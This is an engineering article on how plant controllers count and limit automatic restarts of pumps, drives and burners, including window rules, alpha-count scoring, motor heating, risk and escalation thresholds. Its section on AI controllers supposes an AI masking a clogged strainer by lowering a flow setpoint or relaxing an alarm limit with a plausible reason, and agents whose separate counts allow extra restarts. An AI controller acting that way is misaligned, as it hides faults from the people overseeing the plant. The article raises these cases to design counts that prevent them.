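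Counting by cause avoids that problem if the controller knows the cause, but the cause can be uncertain, as with the LME blink codes. Siemens lists dirty fuel valves and dirty flame detectors as possible causes of both failed ignition and repeated loss of flame, so one dirty valve could produce both codes. A separate limit of three for each code would then allow six repetitions for the same valve. An AI controller that writes its own diagnosis in free text could split the count further by calling the same fault "low suction pressure" at 02:00 and "possible cavitation" at 02:40.

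For most plants, it makes sense to count restarts both by machine and by function, and to escalate when either count reaches its limit. The machine count protects the motor, whose permitted starts depend on its design. The function count shows when restarts are alternating between machines. A count by cause helps the engineer who investigates, but it should not be able to delay an escalation.

### Actions by AI controllers

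Burner controls have only a few possible responses. An AI controller can change dozens of settings, and many of those changes can keep a faulty machine running without a restart. A limit that covers only starts would not restrict those changes.

Changing a setpoint is the most common case. Suppose the pressure ahead of the strainer is 2.0 bar and the clogged strainer lowers it by 1.5 bar at full flow. The pump's inlet pressure is then 0.5 bar, below the trip setting of 0.6 bar. The pressure lost in a strainer rises roughly with the square of the flow. If the AI controller lowers the flow setpoint by 20%, the loss falls to 1.5 × 0.8², or 0.96 bar, and the inlet pressure rises to 1.04 bar. That is above the trip setting and just above the alarm setting of 1.0 bar. The pump stops tripping and the alarm clears, but the strainer is still clogged.

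A setpoint change made to recover from a fault should count as a recovery action, though not as a restart. But a controller that optimises energy use may move the same setpoint every few minutes, so counting every change would make the limit useless. A plant can count a change if the controller makes it during a related alarm or trip, or within a fixed time afterwards, or if it takes the setpoint outside its usual range. The test should depend on the plant's signals, not on the AI model's stated reason for the change.

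A switch to a spare uses up redundancy, so it should count once for the process function and once as a start of the spare machine. A planned weekly changeover to even out wear should count only toward the total of all starts.

Relaxing an alarm limit should count as a recovery action, even if the AI controller gives a good reason for it. The change leaves every physical condition as it was. Lowering the pump's alarm limit from 1.0 to 0.7 bar, for instance, would silence the alarm at 0.9 bar, where the first sign of trouble appeared in the original example. The plant should therefore keep counting how often the pressure crosses the old limit. Only people following a formal procedure should be able to change trip settings.

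Reloading the AI model or restarting a software agent does not count as a pump restart, because it does nothing to the pump. If the software crashed or stopped responding, its restart belongs in a separate count for the AI controller, whose own faults can also recur. More importantly, neither action should change the pump's count, because a newly started agent may have no record of the two restarts its predecessor ordered and would then treat the next trip as the first. The LMS14 follows a similar rule, since cycling its power does not give an operator five new resets.

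The count also has to belong to the pump and its function when several agents work on one plant, because three agents with three restarts each could otherwise start the pump nine times. If an agent receives no reply to a start command and sends it again, counting closures of the contactor prevents the repeated message from counting as a second restart. Requests that a validator rejects should not count as restarts either, but the log should include them, because ten rejected requests to start a pump are a good reason for a person to look at it.

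### The recovery record

A bare total can't show whether three restarts followed three power dips or one clogged strainer. Some burner controls already keep a little more. The display unit for the LME39 shows the type of error and a start-up counter. A record that would let someone check the count and investigate the fault needs these fields:

- the machine and the process function it serves
- the times of the fault, the recovery command and the next fault, if there was one
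- the first cause indicated, with the readings from before the reset
- the action taken, including the old and new values of any changed setting
- who or what ordered it, from where, and the software version if it was an AI controller
- the counts for the machine and the function after the action
- the outcome, the measurement that confirmed it and how long the equipment had run by then

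## Rules for counting restarts

A controller that keeps this record still needs a rule for counting the restarts. Practical rules drop old restarts from the count, because a lifetime total would eventually exceed any fixed limit, even for a healthy pump that trips twice a year on power dips. The rules differ mainly in when they drop old restarts.

Motor drives are useful for comparing the rules because their makers publish the settings. A drive, or inverter, is the electronic unit that powers a motor and sets its speed. It trips by itself on faults such as excess current or low supply voltage, and an engineer can usually set it to reset some of those faults and restart the motor. Many drives can also take an outside signal, such as the feed pump's low-pressure trip, as an "external fault" and handle it the same way.

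### Consecutive attempts

The simplest rule counts failures in a row:

1. At each trip, check how long the motor ran after the last restart.
2. If it ran for less than a set proving time, add 1 to the count. Otherwise set the count to zero.
3. If the count has reached the limit, leave the motor off. Otherwise restart it.

The drive described in WEG's *CFW-11 Programming Manual* disables automatic resets when the same fault has returned three times in a row, each time within 30 seconds of a reset. The fault's fourth occurrence therefore leaves the motor off.

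This rule works for a permanent fault such as a short circuit, but not for a defect that takes a while to reappear. In the log, the pump with the clogged strainer twice tripped 20 seconds after a restart, which would bring the count to two. It then ran for 34 minutes, so the trip at 02:40 would set the count back to zero.

The proving time can be very short. On the drives in Siemens' *SINAMICS S120 Function Manual* (2006), a start counts as successful one second after the motor is magnetised, and the drive then restores the full number of attempts. A motor that failed two seconds later every time would never use up its attempts. Another Siemens manual chapter, *Monitoring, Functions, and Protective Functions*, gives a wait of four seconds. By 2016, Siemens had given some drives a separate setting for this time, with a maximum of 10,000 seconds (about 2 hours 47 minutes). That maximum is long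 enough to catch the clogged strainer but not a fault that returns every six hours.

The drive in Lenze's *8400 User Manual* has a limit on unsuccessful resets, which an intermittent fault may never reach.

### Fixed and sliding windows

A window rule ignores whether the restarts succeeded and counts how many fall within a period. With a fixed window, the controller does the following:

1. At the first restart, start a timer and set the count to 1.
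2. Add 1 for each further restart.
3. If the count reaches the limit before the timer runs out, allow no more restarts. If the timer runs out first, set the count to zero.

Danfoss drives count automatic resets over a period of ten minutes. According to the manual page *14-20 Reset Mode*, an engineer can choose a limit of up to 20 resets, or no limit. If the drive reaches the limit within that period, it switches to manual reset. Otherwise, the counter returns to zero.

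A fixed window can miss a burst of restarts that spans its end. Suppose the limit is five restarts in ten minutes and a motor restarts at 0, 7, 8 and 9 minutes. The count reaches four, then resets to zero when the window ends at 10 minutes. The motor restarts again at 11, 12, 13 and 14 minutes, which brings the new count to four. It has restarted seven times between minutes 7 and 14 without reaching the limit.

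A sliding window prevents this because it has no fixed end:

1. Keep a list of the times of recent restarts.
2. At each trip, delete the times that are older than the window.
3. If the list still holds as many times as the limit allows, leave the motor off. Otherwise restart it and add the time to the list.

In the same example, the list at 13 minutes would hold 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12, so the controller would block the next restart.

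Neither kind of window stops a fault that recurs slowly enough to stay under the limit. With a limit of five restarts in ten minutes, a motor that restarts four times every ten minutes can continue indefinitely, at 576 restarts a day.

### ABB and SEW drives with the same fault

ABB's drives appear to count automatic resets over a sliding window. The *ACS580 standard control program Firmware manual* (2022) describes a maximum number of resets for "any period of this length", which can be 1 to 600 seconds (default 30). The maximum can be 0 to 5 and defaults to 0, so the function is off until someone turns it on. The delay before each attempt can be 0 to 120 seconds (default 0).

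However, according to a note under the window setting, each attempt starts a new window if the fault condition remains. If the permitted resets take longer than the window, the drive keeps trying until the cause of the fault is gone. ABB's *ACS880 primary control program Firmware manual* has the same note for another range of drives.

Suppose an engineer sets a limit of five resets, a 10-second delay and the default 30-second window, and the fault persists. The drive attempts a reset every 10 seconds after the trip. The fifth attempt comes 40 seconds after the first, so no 30-second window contains all five and the drive never reaches the limit. It makes 8,640 attempts a day.

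These attempts do not turn the motor while the fault is still present. But an engineer who set the number to 5 may believe that the drive gives up within a minute, when in fact it could start the motor hours later, as soon as the fault signal clears. The settings have to satisfy

number of resets × delay < window

With a 60-second window, the five attempts take 50 seconds, so the limit works. With the longest delay, five attempts take 600 seconds, which equals the longest window and leaves no margin.

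Even when set correctly, an ABB drive counts resets over a period of at most ten minutes. If a fault clears and comes back every three minutes, no ten-minute period contains more than four resets, so the drive can restart the motor 480 times a day without exceeding its limit of five resets per period.

SEW-Eurodrive, a German maker of drives, limits the number of restarts without using a time window. At Auto-5, the highest setting in SEW-Eurodrive's *Auto-1*, the drive tries to restart up to five times, at intervals of 20 seconds. If the last attempt fails, the drive stays shut down until someone presses the Reset key. The persistent fault that an ABB drive might try to reset 8,640 times a day would therefore end this drive's restart attempts after about 100 seconds.

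Disconnecting the SEW drive from its power supply restores its allowance of five automatic resets. The instructions name no other way to reset the counter, such as a period of running without faults. Another SEW drive, covered in SEW-Eurodrive's *P841 Auto reset*, also allows five automatic resets and then none until a specified event begins a new series.

A count that lasts until the power goes off can be both too strict and too lenient. Five harmless voltage dips over two years could use up the allowance. An electrician who switches off the supply to clean the cabinet restores the full allowance without repairing anything, and so does a power cut. If the defect is a loose supply connection that sometimes cuts all power to the drive, the defect itself resets the count.

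### Growing delays between attempts

A controller can also wait longer after each failure:

1. After a trip, wait for the first delay and try to restart.
2. If the attempt fails, choose a longer delay and try again.
3. Stop when the total time or the number of attempts reaches its limit.
4. After a successful restart, go back to the first delay.

Schneider Electric's *ATV32 or ATV320 automatic restart configuration* describes drives that wait 1 second before the first restart attempt, 5 seconds before the second, 10 seconds before the third and a minute before each later one. By default, the attempts end after five minutes, and the drive stays off until someone switches the power off and on. If each attempt takes no time, the drive makes seven attempts, at 1, 6, 16, 76, 136, 196 and 256 seconds after the trip.

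When the delay between restarts grows with each attempt, the early attempts quickly restore a motor after a momentary dip, and the later ones allow for a disturbance that lasts two or three minutes. Five attempts at one-second intervals would be over before such a disturbance ended. Longer waits also give a hot motor some time to cool. The delay can grow too slowly to help much, though. Schneider Electric's *How is automatic restart configured on the ATV21 / ATV212 drive?* describes drives that add one second to the delay each time, so all ten permitted attempts take only 55 seconds.

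The time limit applies to a single failure to restart. If the drive restarts the motor after one second and the motor trips again an hour later, the next series of attempts begins with a one-second delay, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely.

Without a limit, growing delays only make the attempts less frequent. If the first wait is one minute and each wait is twice as long as the one before, a persistent fault leads to ten attempts in the first day, and the tenth follows a wait of 512 minutes. This puts little strain on the motor, but the pump could be out of use for more than eight hours without anyone being told that it needs attention. Schneider Electric's *Auto reset*, for a range of motor starters, includes a setting that repeats the attempts indefinitely.

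### A score that decays with time

Under each of these rules, a past restart suddenly stops counting at some point. The count can instead fall gradually, as it does in the drives described in the manual chapter *Main Setup [200]*. Each trip adds 1 to a hidden counter, and the counter falls by 1 if there are no trips for more than ten minutes. With a limit of five, the drive will not reset the sixth trip.

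If a fault recurs every 9 minutes, the counter never falls, and the drive stops at the sixth trip, 45 minutes after the first. If it recurs every 11 minutes, the counter loses each point before the next trip, and the drive restarts the motor about 130 times a day.

Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues (2000), in *Threshold-based mechanisms to discriminate transient from intermittent faults*, developed a more general method called alpha-count. They designed it for computers, where a single error may mean nothing but a series of them may point to a failing part. The controller checks at regular steps whether a fault has occurred since the last step, and updates a score:

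- if there was a fault, new score = old score + 1
- if there was no fault, new score = *K* × old score

*K* is a constant between 0 and 1. When the score rises above a threshold, the controller treats the fault as probably not transient and stops restarting the equipment.

Suppose a step is one hour, *K* is 0.99 and the threshold is 3. If a fault occurs every six hours, the five fault-free hours between faults multiply the score by 0.99⁵, or 0.951. If a fault occurs every ten days, the 239 fault-free hours between faults multiply it by 0.99²³⁹, or 0.091. The table shows the score immediately after each fault.

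| Fault | Every 6 hours | Every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 1.95 | 1.09 |
| Third | 2.86 | 1.10 |
| Fourth | 3.72 | 1.10 |

The fault that recurs every six hours pushes the score over the threshold at its fourth occurrence, 18 hours after the first. The fault that recurs every ten days never raises the score above about 1.1, however long it keeps recurring.

For a fault that recurs regularly every *n* steps, the score after each fault approaches

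1 / (1 − *K*ⁿ⁻¹)

With these settings, a fault that recurs every 41 hours crosses the threshold only at its 13th occurrence, after about 20 days, and one that recurs every 42 hours never crosses it. Alpha-count therefore also has a cut-off, but it is much longer than that of a ten-minute window, and the controller has to store only one number.

Raising *K* to 0.999 moves the cut-off, so the ten-day fault would cross the threshold at its fifth occurrence, after 40 days. A harmless power dip every ten days would cross it at the same point. The choice of *K* therefore depends on how much harm would come from missing a recurring fault and how much from treating harmless dips as one.

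The method assumes that lasting defects cause failures more often than outside disturbances do. Serafini, Suri and colleagues state this assumption in *A Tunable Add-On Diagnostic Protocol for Time-Triggered Systems*. They call a computer on a vehicle's network healthy if it suffers only sporadic outside disturbances, and unhealthy if it has an internal fault, which they expect to recur sooner. The assumption would be wrong at a plant where the supply voltage dips every afternoon. A sound pump there would build up a high score, even though the power supply is what needs repair.

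Some evidence suggests that counting of this kind can find fairly rare faults. Serafini, Bondavalli and Suri, in *Online Diagnosis and Recovery* (2007), analysed a related method for prototype car and aircraft networks. With suitable settings, it could exclude computers whose hidden faults appeared only once every ten hours on average. Transient faults almost never led to an exclusion, provided the vehicles' functions could tolerate brief outages. The prototypes were electronic, so the result supports the method but not any particular numbers for a pump.

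Their analysis also shows that step length can distort the score. If the controller checks too often, it counts one long disturbance several times. In the hourly example, a four-hour supply problem that registered at each check would bring the score to 4 by itself. A plant can avoid this by adding to the score only when the controller orders a restart.

The two vehicle studies use separate counters for penalties and rewards. An error adds to the penalty, and a more serious error can add more. After enough correct steps in a row, the system stops treating a computer as suspect. For a pump, a failed start might add 2 to the penalty and a trip after an hour of running might add 1.

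*A new Heuristic to Discriminate Transient from Intermittent Faults* (1998) found that adding a second threshold improved alpha-count's performance and made it easier to tune. In that version, the system takes a suspected component out of use but can bring it back later. A plant could adapt this by requesting maintenance when the score passes 2 and ending automatic restarts when it passes 3. For the six-hourly fault, it would request maintenance at the third trip, six hours before the pump shut down and stayed off.

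### Why a short and a long count are needed together

The fault that trips the pump every six hours never reaches a limit of three restarts in ten minutes. After the controller restarts the pump, the list holds one restart. Ten minutes later the list is empty, and the next trip is still almost six hours away, so the count never exceeds one. The controller therefore restarts the pump 120 times in 30 days.

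Alpha-count with hourly steps has the opposite weakness. If the pump trips 20 seconds after every restart, the score rises by only 1 an hour, because the controller records only whether a fault occurred in each hour. The score does not pass 3 until the fourth hour, by which time the motor may have started more than 500 times.

The table compares a limit of three restarts in 24 hours, which might seem to solve both problems, with the other two rules. It shows when each rule would first leave the pump off under several patterns of trips.

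| Pattern of trips | Three restarts in 10 minutes | Three restarts in 24 hours | Alpha-count, hourly steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds after every restart | Fourth trip, after 1 minute | Fourth trip, after 1 minute | Fourth hour |
| Every 30 minutes | Never | Fourth trip, after 90 minutes | Fourth hour |
| Every 6 hours | Never | Fourth trip, after 18 hours | Fourth trip, after 18 hours |
| Every 9 hours | Never | Never | Fourth trip, after 27 hours |
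| Every 10 days | Never | Never | Never |
| Four power dips 15 minutes apart, then none | Never | Fourth trip | Never |

The 24-hour limit works well for most recurring faults, but it shuts down a healthy pump after four power dips in an hour during a storm. Raising the limit to ten a day would prevent that, but it would also allow ten starts in a few minutes, which could overheat the motor. With only one count, the plant has to apply the same limit to a short burst of restarts as to a whole day.

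Using two counts removes the conflict. The short count limits how often the motor can restart, and its limit depends on what the motor can withstand. The long count detects faults that keep returning, and it can treat all the restarts in a stormy hour as one event because the short count already protects the motor. The controller updates both counts at every restart and leaves the equipment off if either reaches its limit. A limit of three restarts in ten minutes, combined with alpha-count, would stop the first four patterns in the table and allow the restarts after power dips.

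The ten-day fault would still go undetected. A third score with *K* = 0.999 would detect it in 40 days. Harmless disturbances could also raise that score, so using it to trigger an inspection would make more sense than using it to stop the pump.

The drive can keep the short count, but the long one usually has to be kept elsewhere because the drives' built-in windows last minutes. The plant's controller may also be unable to rely on the drive for restart data. Yaskawa says its GA700 drive records no fault history if an automatic restart succeeds. A setting also determines whether the fault relay signals a fault during the restart. If the relay doesn't signal a fault, the controller would have to detect each restart from the motor's speed or current. Otherwise the long count could stay at zero while the drive restarted the motor several times a day.

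### Power loss, software updates and repairs

A restart count that covers days or weeks has to be kept through anything that happens to the controller in that time, including a power cut. Many drives do not do this. A power cut restores the SEW drive's five restart attempts. It also releases a Schneider ATV320 that has stopped attempting restarts, just as if a technician had switched it off and on.

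Drives commonly keep such data in permanent memory. According to WEG's *CFW-11 User Manual*, the drive clears an active fault when the power returns, but it keeps the code of that fault and the nine before it. It also keeps its running hours and its estimate of motor overload, so switching the power off does not reset the estimate while the motor is still hot. The list of saved data does not include the number of automatic resets. A plant should store that number too, as the LMS14 burner control does with its lockout.

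For the long count, the controller should ignore time when the power was off and let the score decay only with hours of running. A stopped pump cannot show a fault, so a week without trips means nothing if the pump was off. Suppose the score is 2.86 after the third fault and the pump then stands idle for a week. If the controller kept multiplying by 0.99 every hour, the score would fall to 0.53 and most of the evidence would be lost.

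The short count should instead go by clock time, because a motor cools while it is off. If the controller cannot tell how long the power was off, the safe assumption is that the restarts on its list have just happened.

A software update or software restart should leave both counts unchanged, because neither fixes a physical fault such as a clogged strainer or a loose wire. SEW-Eurodrive's *Software reset* describes a reset that clears the active fault message and has the same effect as switching the device on. If a controller keeps its count only in working memory, such a reset would also erase the count.

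An update can also disable a limit without changing the stored number. Suppose the new software recalculates the score every minute instead of every hour, but the engineers leave *K* at 0.99. The score now halves in 69 minutes instead of 69 hours. The six-hourly fault used to push the score over the threshold at its fourth occurrence, but now the score never rises above about 1.03. The correct value for one-minute steps is 0.99 to the power of 1/60, or about 0.99983. Engineers can catch this mistake by running an old log through the new software and checking that it would stop the pump at the same trip as before.

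Only a repair justifies clearing the long count. On the Danfoss drives and those in *Main Setup [200]*, however, a manual reset sets the counter to zero whether or not anyone has looked at the machine, so an operator who presses the button at the start of every shift could keep a defective motor running indefinitely. A plant can instead require the person who clears the long count to enter what they found and what they did. The old score and the list of restarts should stay in the log in case the diagnosis is wrong.

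Setting the score to zero after a repair assumes that the repair worked. If the technician tightened the wrong wire, the score would not cross the threshold until the six-hourly fault had caused another four trips. The plant could set the score to 2.5 instead. Any fault within the next 22 hours of running would then take it above 3 and bring the technician back. If the repair had worked, the score would gradually fall.

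The repair should not clear the short count. A technician may need only five minutes to clean the strainer, and the motor will still be hot from its last three starts.

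## Choosing the limit

A plant can base a recovery limit on the heat a motor can withstand, the danger each restart creates, how often healthy equipment trips, or the consequences of calling a person too early or too late. For the same pump, these criteria can lead to limits as different as three restarts a week and no restarts.

### Heat from starting

A motor draws its highest current as it starts, when the shaft is not yet turning. The heat in its windings rises with the square of the current:

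heat per second = current² × resistance

*Keep on Running* (Payne, Miguel and colleagues, 2022) works through the figures for a 300-horsepower motor (about 224 kilowatts) on a centrifugal pump. Its starting current is 6.13 times its full-load current, so the windings heat up about 38 times as fast during a start as at full load. The rotor, the part that turns, also heats up, and almost none of its heat escapes during the few seconds of a start.

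When hot, this rotor can withstand its starting current for 21.3 seconds. A normal start takes 6.5 seconds, so it uses 30.5% (6.5 / 21.3) of the rotor's thermal capacity. Three starts in a row from cold use 91.5%, and a fourth would overheat the rotor. After hours at full load, the motor has much less thermal capacity left, mainly because the fixed windings are already at 91% of their limit. The protective relay then allows one start immediately and a second after about ten minutes. By the same formula, a third would require roughly another half hour's wait.

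In the log of the pump with the clogged strainer, the controller started the motor at 02:02, 02:04 and 02:06. If that pump had used this motor and had been running at full load, the relay would have blocked the start at 02:04. A limit of three restarts in ten minutes, the example used to compare the counting rules, would be too high for this motor.

An engineer without such detailed data can use the general allowance in MG 1, the motor standard of the US National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA). *Safe Starting of Motors* (Bryan, 2015) summarizes it as "2 cold/1 hot starts", meaning that a motor must withstand two starts in succession from the temperature of its surroundings, coasting to rest in between, or one start from its normal operating temperature. The international standard IEC 60034-12 has the same rule. NEMA now publishes its standard as MG 00001 (Bishop, 2025, *What's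 New in NEMA MG 00001-2024 Besides the Title*).

The allowance permits a further start once the motor has cooled to its normal operating temperature. It does not set an hourly quota. Someone asking a question on NEMA's *MG 1 FAQ* page had heard that it meant two cold starts per hour but could not find "per hour" in the clause. The allowance also assumes a normal supply voltage and a load that is not too hard to accelerate. A heavy fan takes longer than a pump to reach full speed, so its motor draws the high starting current for longer.

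Cooling can take longer than operators expect, because a stopped motor's fan moves no air. If the 300-horsepower motor trips because its rotor overheated, it needs about 110 minutes before the next start. Payne and colleagues also describe a 2,000-kilowatt motor that tripped on overload and needed 53 minutes. Its operators were used to waiting 8 minutes after a normal stop and suspected that the relay settings were wrong, but they were correct. A fixed restart delay that works after a normal stop can therefore be much too short after an overload.

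Sources agree less on how many starts a motor can take over its life. ABB's *Manual for induction motors and generators* suggests a maximum of 1,000 starts a year in a typical application, and counts each start as 20 hours of running when scheduling maintenance. A fault that trips a pump every six hours causes 1,460 restarts a year, which would count as 29,200 running hours on top of the 8,760 in the year. A service that ABB recommends every 8,000 hours would then be due about every 11 weeks. However, *Turn Motors Off When Not in Use*, a 2012 tip sheet from the US Department of Energy's Advanced Manufacturing Office, says there is "no known relationship" between the number of starts and normal motor life. Motors on irrigation wells start often and can still last 15 years or more.

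Both publications warn against starts in quick succession, which can damage the insulation and crack the rotor. A short-term limit is therefore much better supported than a yearly one, and reaching 1,000 starts in a year is a better reason to schedule maintenance than to stop a pump.

The starting method also matters. Starting at reduced voltage lowers the current but makes the start longer, so Bryan expects the same total heat. A variable-speed drive brings the motor up to speed more gently, and ABB adds no extra hours for starts on such a drive. Heat may not limit restarts much for those motors.

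### The danger in each restart

A restart can be dangerous even if the motor is cool. It might ignite unburned gas, or push liquid through a seal that the last trip damaged. If each restart has a probability *p* of causing harm, and the restarts are independent, the chance of harm at least once in *n* restarts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in 1,000, three restarts carry a 0.3% risk of harm, but a fault that recurs every six hours causes 1,460 restarts in a year, which carry a 77% risk. A plant can also use the formula to set a limit. If it accepts a 1% chance of harm a year, it could allow ten restarts a year if *p* is one in 1,000, but only one if *p* is one in 100.

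An engineer may not know *p* to within a factor of ten, and *p* may not stay constant. For example, a second ignition attempt without a purge is more dangerous than the first, so the formula would understate the risk. Where nobody can show that *p* is small, the limit should be zero. The Siemens burner controls apply this rule when they lock out immediately on a flame signal during the purge.

Restarts also place extra demands on the protective trip, and an engineer can calculate how much these add to the risk. Suppose that the feed pump's trip is a safety function, that it fails dangerously once in 50 years on average, and that technicians test it every year. A failure then goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the trip is out of action about 1% of the time. If the analysis assumed one demand on the trip every ten years, it would predict an accident once in 1,000 years:

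accidents per year = demands per year × chance that the trip fails = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

If the controller restarts the pump three times into the same fault, each fault causes four demands instead of one, and the predicted rate becomes one accident in 250 years. If the fault comes back every six hours without limit, a demand will follow within hours of any failure of the trip, so simple multiplication no longer works. The plant can then expect an accident about as often as the trip fails. That is once in 50 years, 20 times as often as the analysis predicted. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, a white paper from the functional safety company exida, similarly concludes that accidents can be nearly ten times as frequent as the tolerable limit if demands are more frequent than designers assumed. It recommends that designers always assume at least one demand in ten years.

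*Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* (Grone, 2019) describes a refinery that made this kind of error with a process heater. Its safety team had assumed that low fuel gas pressure would trip the heater about once in 30 years. Budget cuts later reduced maintenance of the fuel gas strainer from every three months to once a year. The gas was dirty, the strainer clogged, and the heater tripped five times in five years. The protective system passed its regular tests throughout, and no one noticed the problem until an auditor asked why the strainer had been replaced so often.

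The auditor's recalculation raised the required safety integrity level from 1 to 3. Each step on this scale means ten times as much risk reduction, so a thirtyfold increase in demands can raise the level by one or two steps. Counting the trips would have revealed the problem much sooner. If the heater had really tripped once every 30 years on average, the chance of two or more trips in five years would have been about 1.2%, so the second trip was good evidence that the assumption was wrong.

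A plant should count demands on a safety function over years, and a second demand may be enough to require a review. NTNU and SINTEF, two Norwegian research institutions, describe a function with more than one demand a year as operating in high-demand mode. HSE expresses reliability in that mode as a failure rate per hour.

### How often a healthy pump trips

Many restarts neither overheat a motor nor endanger anyone. For these, the limit serves to distinguish equipment with a lasting defect from healthy equipment that has stopped a few times by chance.

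If trips are independent and happen at a steady average rate, the number in a given period follows the Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly *k* trips is

e^(−*m*) × *m*ᵏ / *k*!

where *m* is the average number in the period. Suppose that a healthy pump trips 0.1 times a day on average, from unrelated causes such as power dips, and that a pump with a recurring fault trips once a day. Over a week, *m* is 0.7 for the healthy pump and 7 for the faulty one. The table shows how often each would exceed various limits.

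| Restarts allowed in a week | Trip that leaves the pump off | Healthy pump, chance per week | Faulty pump, chance per week | False escalations a year from 100 healthy pumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second | 15.6% | 99.3% | 810 |
| 2 | Third | 3.4% | 97.0% | 178 |
| 3 | Fourth | 0.6% | 91.8% | 30 |
| 4 | Fifth | 0.08% | 82.7% | 4 |

Allowing three restarts instead of two prevents about five out of six false escalations, but it delays the response to real faults. The faulty pump reaches its third trip after about three days on average and its fourth after about four, so escalation happens about a day later. At these rates, the higher limit is probably worth the delay. It is not worth it for a fault that trips the pump only once every three days, because four trips would occur in only 21% of weeks. The plant would need a longer window to detect such a fault.

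Even with a false escalation rate of 0.6%, a large share of escalations can be false if few pumps are faulty. If one pump in 100 has a recurring fault in a given week, a limit of three restarts leads to about 0.9 true and 0.6 false escalations per 100 pumps, so nearly 40% of escalations are false. With a limit of two, nearly 80% are.

Aircraft maintenance has a more extreme version of this problem. In *Placement of alert thresholds on abnormality scores*, Massé, Humeau and colleagues want no more than 5% of alerts to be false, because an unnecessary alert can lead a mechanic to remove a sound component. They put the typical chance of a particular defect at one in a million per flight. To meet the target, the chance of an alert on a healthy flight has to be below about five in 100 million. Achieving that with a single flight's readings would require a threshold far outside the normal range,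 so they require repeated evidence, such as abnormal readings on seven of nine consecutive flights.

Researchers set a warning limit for a valve that supplies air to start an engine. They learned its usual opening delay from 50 normal starts, then counted longer delays. The rule gave a warning both times a valve was later removed because it would not open, though an intermittent electrical contact may have caused one of these failures. Two cases are too few to show how often the rule would miss a fault, but the example shows how a plant can derive a limit from its own records of normal operation.

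Those records need to be long enough to estimate the trip rate reliably. Three trips in 30 days is an average of 0.1 a day, but a pump with a true average of 0.22 a day has a one in ten chance of tripping three times or fewer in that period. A healthy pump would exceed three restarts in 7% of weeks at 0.22 trips a day, compared with 0.6% at 0.1. With 30 trips in 300 days, the same cautious calculation gives 1.3% of weeks.

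The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose thunderstorms cause all of the healthy pump's trips, with one storm every 40 days on average and four trips per storm. The pump still averages 0.1 trips a day, but it now has four or more trips in about 16% of weeks, nearly 30 times the share given in the table.

An engineer can check for this by comparing the variance of the weekly counts with their average. The two are equal for independent trips, but in the storm example the variance is four times the average. The engineer can then record each storm as one event in the long count.

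### Updating the probability of a fault

A weekly count is the same for four trips in one day as for four spread over the week, and it doesn't reflect how common lasting faults are. *Optimal Discrimination between Transient and Permanent Faults* (Pizza, Strigini and colleagues, 1998) presents a method that uses both the timing of faults and how common lasting ones are, designed for computer modules that are tested regularly.

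Before each test, the method assigns a probability to three possibilities: the module has no fault, it has a transient fault, or it has a permanent one. "Permanent" here includes intermittent faults. After the test, whether the module passed or failed, Bayes' rule updates each probability:

new probability = old probability × (chance of this result if the possibility is true) / (overall chance of this result)

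Before the next test, the method adds the small chance that a new fault has appeared in the meantime.

In one example, a computer tests itself for one minute in every hour. It develops a permanent fault about once in 83,000 hours, and such a fault makes it fail 90% of its tests. Transient faults are ten times as frequent, but they affect a test's result only if they happen during that minute.

Suppose the computer has passed a long series of tests and then fails one. Out of a million such tests, about 12 would fail because of a permanent fault, 0.6 because of a transient fault, and 1 because the check was wrong. The probability of a permanent fault is therefore 12 / 13.6, or 88%.

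If transient faults are 100 times as frequent as permanent ones, they cause 6 failures in a million, and the probability drops to 63%. If they are 1,000 times as frequent, and the check also overlooks a fifth of wrong results, it drops to 20%. Published estimates of this ratio for computers range from 4 to 1,000, so one failed test can be much stronger evidence of a permanent fault in one system than in another.

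The 20% case also shows the effect of timing. When each failure is followed by eight passes, the probability after a failure rises slowly to 35% and stays there. One failure after only six passes then raises it to 80%, and three more at intervals of seven passes raise it to 97%. As with alpha-count, failures add up only if they are close enough together, but here the fault rates and the quality of the test determine the cut-off. These examples are calculated, not taken from working equipment, so they do not show how well the estimates would hold in a plant.

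The same reasoning works for the feed pump. A faulty pump trips ten times as often as a healthy one, so each trip multiplies the odds of a recurring fault by 10. Each day that passes multiplies them by e^(−0.9), or 0.41, because a faulty pump would probably have tripped. The result also depends on how likely a fault was at the start of the week:

| Trips in seven days | Probability of a recurring fault if 1 pump in 20 has one | If 1 pump in 200 has one |
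|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 49% | 8% |
| 5 | 91% | 48% |

If all four trips came within a day, the probability for the first pump would be over 99%. A thunderstorm could produce the same pattern, however, and this simple version would wrongly attribute the trips to the pump with high confidence. The calculation therefore needs to include a disturbance affecting the whole plant as another possible cause, with trips on neighbouring machines as evidence for it. Pizza and colleagues suggest this kind of extension, with several categories of fault.

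### The cost of calling too early or too late

A plant facing a 49% chance of a recurring fault still has to decide what to do. Pizza and colleagues keep the diagnosis separate from this decision because the same probability can justify different actions. Airlines and telephone companies often replace modules that later turn out to be sound, at considerable cost. A spacecraft can run out of spares if it discards sound modules, but may fail altogether if it keeps a faulty one.

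Their rule is to choose the action with the lower expected loss. For a pump, let *P* be the probability of a recurring fault, *F* the cost of a false escalation, and *D* the extra cost of leaving a recurring fault alone for longer. The plant should escalate if

*P* × *D* > (1 − *P*) × *F*

or, put another way, if *P* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *D*).

Suppose a false escalation costs $2,000 in labour and lost production, and that delay when the pump is faulty costs $18,000 on average because the motor might burn out. The plant should then escalate once the probability of a fault is above 10%. If 1 pump in 20 is faulty, that happens at the fourth trip of the week. If a technician is already on site and a false escalation costs only $500, the threshold falls to about 3% and the plant should escalate at the third trip. If stopping the pump means shutting down the whole column, at a cost of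 $50,000, the threshold rises to 74% and the plant should wait for the fifth.

The estimated harm from a false escalation should include its effect on the people who answer it. A technician who has found nothing wrong on the last ten visits will probably look less carefully on the next. Calling someone to inspect a running pump costs much less than stopping it, so the plant can use a lower threshold for calling than for stopping the pump.

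### Which basis should govern

These bases are not equally important. A plant may weigh the cost of a visit against the cost of a burnt-out motor, but it should not use that calculation to justify a restart that could injure someone. The table shows how the bases might apply to a feed pump with a motor like the one in Payne and colleagues' example.

| Basis | When it should govern | Example limit for the pump |
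|---|---|---|
| Heat | Whenever the motor starts directly from the supply | One restart from hot, then a wait of ten minutes |
| Danger | When a restart could injure someone or place another demand on a safety function | No automatic restart |
| Trip statistics | When a single restart does little harm and the plant has good records | Three restarts a week |
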